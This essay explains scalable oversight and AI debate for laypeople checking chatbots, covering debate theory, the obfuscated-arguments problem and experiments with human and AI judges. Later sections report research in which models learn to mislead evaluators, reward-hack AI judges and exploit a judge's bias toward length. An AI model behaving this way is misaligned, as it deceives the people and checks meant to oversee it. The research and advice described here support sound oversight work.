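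Companies can reduce the effort that checking takes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that links to sources reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. General warnings do little. In one experiment in their review, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with a notice that it can make mistakes as without one. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better in another experiment, which covered three kinds of task. A note that the chatbot often gets recall dates wrong would have helped the woman with the tablets more than a reminder that it makes mistakes.

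## When a weaker judge can check a stronger AI

AI developers have the layperson's problem too, because the human ratings they use in training get less reliable as the models become more capable than the raters. Scalable oversight is research into methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge on their own, often with help from other AI. Most of this research is about training, but a layperson who uses one chatbot to check another is in a similar position, because she has to decide which to believe with less information than either has.

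### Is checking easier than producing?

The central hope of scalable oversight is that checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where checking is easier and examples where it isn't. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Testing the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes years, though proposing it takes seconds.

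The blog post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution seems easier than producing one because people think first of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Its counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. One reply to the post is that the person checking can reject anything she can't follow. If she asks for a program that stops and can't understand the one she gets, she can ask for a simpler one.

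The more important reply for oversight is that a security hole in a large program is very hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed to it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, for a setup in which one AI writes the code and another points out possible bugs.

This helps a layperson check a problem that the AI reports, but not a claim that there are no problems. Suppose a tenant asks an AI about a 40-page lease. If it says clause 12 lets the landlord double the rent, she can read that clause. But to check a claim that the lease contains no traps, she would have to read all 40 pages and be able to recognize a trap. A reader of the blog post raised the same difficulty, that fixing each problem an AI reports doesn't show that no others remain. The lack of a reported flaw is evidence that there is none only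 if the AI is good at finding flaws and has a reason to report them.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed to supply that reason by making two AIs compete. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would train the AIs by having them play this game many times. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question.

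One of their examples is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how the dispute narrows. There are 25 primes up to 100. Alice claims 26 because she wrongly counts 91, and Bob claims 25. The judge doesn't have time to count them all, but she can add, and she can test whether a single number is prime. At each step, Alice must split her count between two smaller ranges, and Bob picks the range whose count he thinks is wrong.

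| Range and Alice's count | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100: 26 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 51–100 |
| 51–100: 11 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 76–100 |
| 76–100: 5 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 89–100 |
| 89–100: 3 | 2 up to 94, 1 above | 89–94 |
| 89–94: 2 | 2 up to 91, none above | 89–91 |
| 89–91: 2 | 1 up to 90, and 91 itself | 91 |

The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob. Before that, she only had to check that each pair of counts added up. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could still have disputed a range each time, but he would have ended up denying something true about a single number. Twenty splits would be enough to settle a dispute over the number of primes up to a million.

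Debates in ordinary language are meant to work in the same way. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening before Bob's answer would have chosen wrongly.

### What the theory promises

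Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, such a program can answer the questions in the class called P. If a single adviser may show it a proposed solution to check, it can also answer those in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. Write $q$ for the question, $x$ for the adviser's statement and $H$ for the judge's verdict. The answer is yes if

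$$\exists x\; H(q, x)$$

that is, if some statement $x$ would make the judge accept. In a debate Bob can reply with a statement $y$, and the condition becomes

$$\exists x\; \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

Alice now needs a statement that convinces the judge no matter what Bob replies. Each further exchange adds another reply she must account for. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question (again as a polynomial), the same judge can decide every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

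The board game Go illustrates how this is possible. A novice can't tell which opening move is best, since that depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. But she can judge a move by watching two perfect players finish one game from it and counting the score. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. The number of points she has to inspect grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a few.

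The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs on the final point. It also assumes that nobody can fake the evidence. Irving and colleagues noted that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. They presented the theorem as an analogy and worried from the start that human judges might hold on to a false belief whatever the honest side argued.

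Their own first experiment avoided most of these problems. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The lying program could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time.

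### Long arguments with one hidden flaw

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates on physics questions with human debaters and human judges. Dishonest debaters found that they could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a number hundreds of digits long. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody can factor it. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X, so it has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. They don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

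Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the false one 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, every step she checks is correct, just as it would be in a sound argument. The honest side can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

The problem undermines the PSPACE result because real debaters have limited computing power and can't find every flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, roughly, a judge can then trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. They also point out that experts are often justifiably confident for reasons they could never spell out in steps a layperson can follow, such as long experience with similar cases. Those answers would be hard to confirm through debate even when they are right.

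*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that in a different kind of debate, the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which removes much of debate's appeal.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim. If neither can find a fault in the other's position, Bob wins.

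Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and neither side knows where it fails. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound. To win, Alice must name a step that Bob has misjudged, but her obfuscation leaves her no better able than Bob to tell which step is false.

This rule also defeats some honest arguments. If all 100 steps are true, Bob is wrong by only one percentage point on each, but together those errors lower the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to stable arguments, in which small changes in the steps' probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion's probability. An argument that needs any 90 of its 100 steps to be true would be stable, because at 99% per step, at least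 90 are almost certain to be true. The paper's example is a programmer who supplies enough tests that the case for the code working doesn't depend on any one of them.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. That is the safer mistake for someone training a powerful AI, though it would frustrate a person who wants to know whether the claim is true. The paper's main theorem originally had an error in its definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected it, and the current version dates from July 2026.

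### Debates with human judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who faced a single consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

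The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, partly because the debate group began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two options. If the debates had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine of the 16 points. Judging by the percentages, the groups also had about 92 and 80 people, too few to show that the debate group ended up more accurate than the consultancy group.

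Verdicts were more accurate when people were confident or when several verdicts were combined. Among people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the group was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help. A layperson could therefore do better by asking a few friends to read the same exchange and vote before they talk about it.

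Judges may hold stronger prior beliefs when the facts are contested. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them true, after a debate or a consultancy, and found that debate helped. The judges couldn't open the scientific articles the AIs cited, so they had to rely on the arguments alone. Someone at home can open the articles, and doing so should help her.

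Without such a check, style can influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues generated debates about short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon or logical fallacies, or fix an early impression in the judge's mind. Across 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

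That estimate is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none in the opposite direction. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. But participants had 50 cents at stake on answering correctly and had to read every speech, and most people checking a chatbot will probably read less carefully.

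Earlier experiments help explain when debate works. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate improved judgments about a text that the debaters could see but the judge couldn't, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiment probably came from the debaters showing the judge useful passages. That fits Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, in which selected quotations helped people but a one-round debate made no clear difference.

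### When the judge is also an AI

Developers can't pay people to judge millions of debates, so much of the research uses a weaker AI as the judge. Debate had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate in which one side must argue for a falsehood can lower a judge's accuracy more if the judge is usually right without help.

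Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. In their version, one AI proposes a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. They tested five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge (Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, for example). In three pairs, debate raised the judge's macro F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

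The successful pairs differed from the rest in having a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that tested the critic's objections instead of repeating them. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges did much less of their own checking after hearing from a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement. If that holds for people, a layperson can ask for one good objection without continuing the exchange.

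Using AI critics without a full debate is an older approach. In studies from 2022 and 2024 that Elasky and colleagues cite, AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also reported problems that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. A related approach, the prover-verifier game, trains a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but Elasky and colleagues note that it doesn't directly reward true conclusions.

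Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse. Laypeople might benefit too, but the judges were all AI models. The two AIs could also settle on the same wrong answer, leaving the judge with nothing to question.

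How far the judge can fall behind depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured capability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. It estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if a trusted model supervised a somewhat stronger one, which could then supervise the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% for finding code with a hidden backdoor, and 9.4% for a wargame. All four rates fell further as the supervised system became stronger. These estimates come from particular games and are weak evidence about a health question, but they suggest that an adversarial format slows the decline without stopping it.

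### Answers trained to convince

A model that learns from a judge's approval can also learn the judge's weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained on an imperfect stand-in for correctness, as chatbots are when they are trained on human ratings. The models got better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right. For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers. On reading questions, those models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

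AI judges have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model learned to satisfy three AI judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy didn't change. Adding a new judge would not have exposed the problem, because a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before ruling on the model's, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong ones. This supports the advice to write down an answer before asking a chatbot. But the AI judge could evidently solve most of these problems itself, which most laypeople can't do with a hard question.

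Debate during training seems to give a weaker judge some protection against being fooled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. With no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. When the model also played a critic that won by exposing errors, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

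They had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to fool the judge.

People are susceptible to the same tactic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy questions. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI increased donations to charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

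The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

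Nobody was there to challenge false claims in these conversations, and most were about matters of opinion with no correct answer. Among people the researchers reached again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But that later decline doesn't help someone deciding tonight whether to take a tablet, and the people in these conversations were hardly able to notice falsehoods by themselves.

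### Setting one chatbot against another

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reading one chatbot's answer is in a consultancy. A good chatbot is wrong much less often than the consultants in the experiments, because the experiments usually assigned them the wrong answer half the time. But when the chatbot is wrong, no one has a reason to tell her. Adding a second chatbot can turn this into something like a debate, and how closely it resembles one depends partly on what she does.

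By default, neither chatbot is rewarded for proving the other wrong. If she pastes one chatbot's answer into the other and asks "is this right?", the second may just agree. If she orders it to attack the answer, it will probably find something to object to even when the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues' critic, which could agree or disagree, is probably a better example to follow. She could ask whether the answer is right and, if not, which single statement is wrong and where she can see that for herself.

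Both chatbots also need the same evidence. If one has searched the web and the other answers from training, they may disagree only because one has access to this week's news. She can give the second chatbot the pages that the first one cited. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, both sides worked from one complete story. Most questions don't come with a complete set of evidence, and both chatbots may have missed the page that would settle the matter.

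Whether a layperson can settle the dispute then depends largely on what the chatbots end up disagreeing about. Suppose the second chatbot tells the woman with the heartburn tablets that the article about the recall has no date, and the first insists that the recall happened last month. She can look up the date on the regulator's website. If they disagree about whether the tablets are safe to take for years, the answer may depend on which of two studies was better designed. She can't judge that, so she is likely to side with whichever chatbot sounds more expert. Asking both to keep to 100 words per turn, the limit in Carro and colleagues' debates, would at least reduce the advantage of writing more.

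A layperson can do least about errors that the AIs share. Carro and Liu and their colleagues made sure that one side in their debates argued for the truth. But if two real chatbots have both relied on the same undated article, they won't disagree, so there will be no debate for her to judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were right. The best judges shared most of their mistakes, and no debate among the models did better than its strongest member alone.

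Telling a chatbot to look for missing dates or sources might still expose such an error, because it can detect that an article has no date even if it treats the story as true. If it finds no problems, she knows only that the two chatbots agree.
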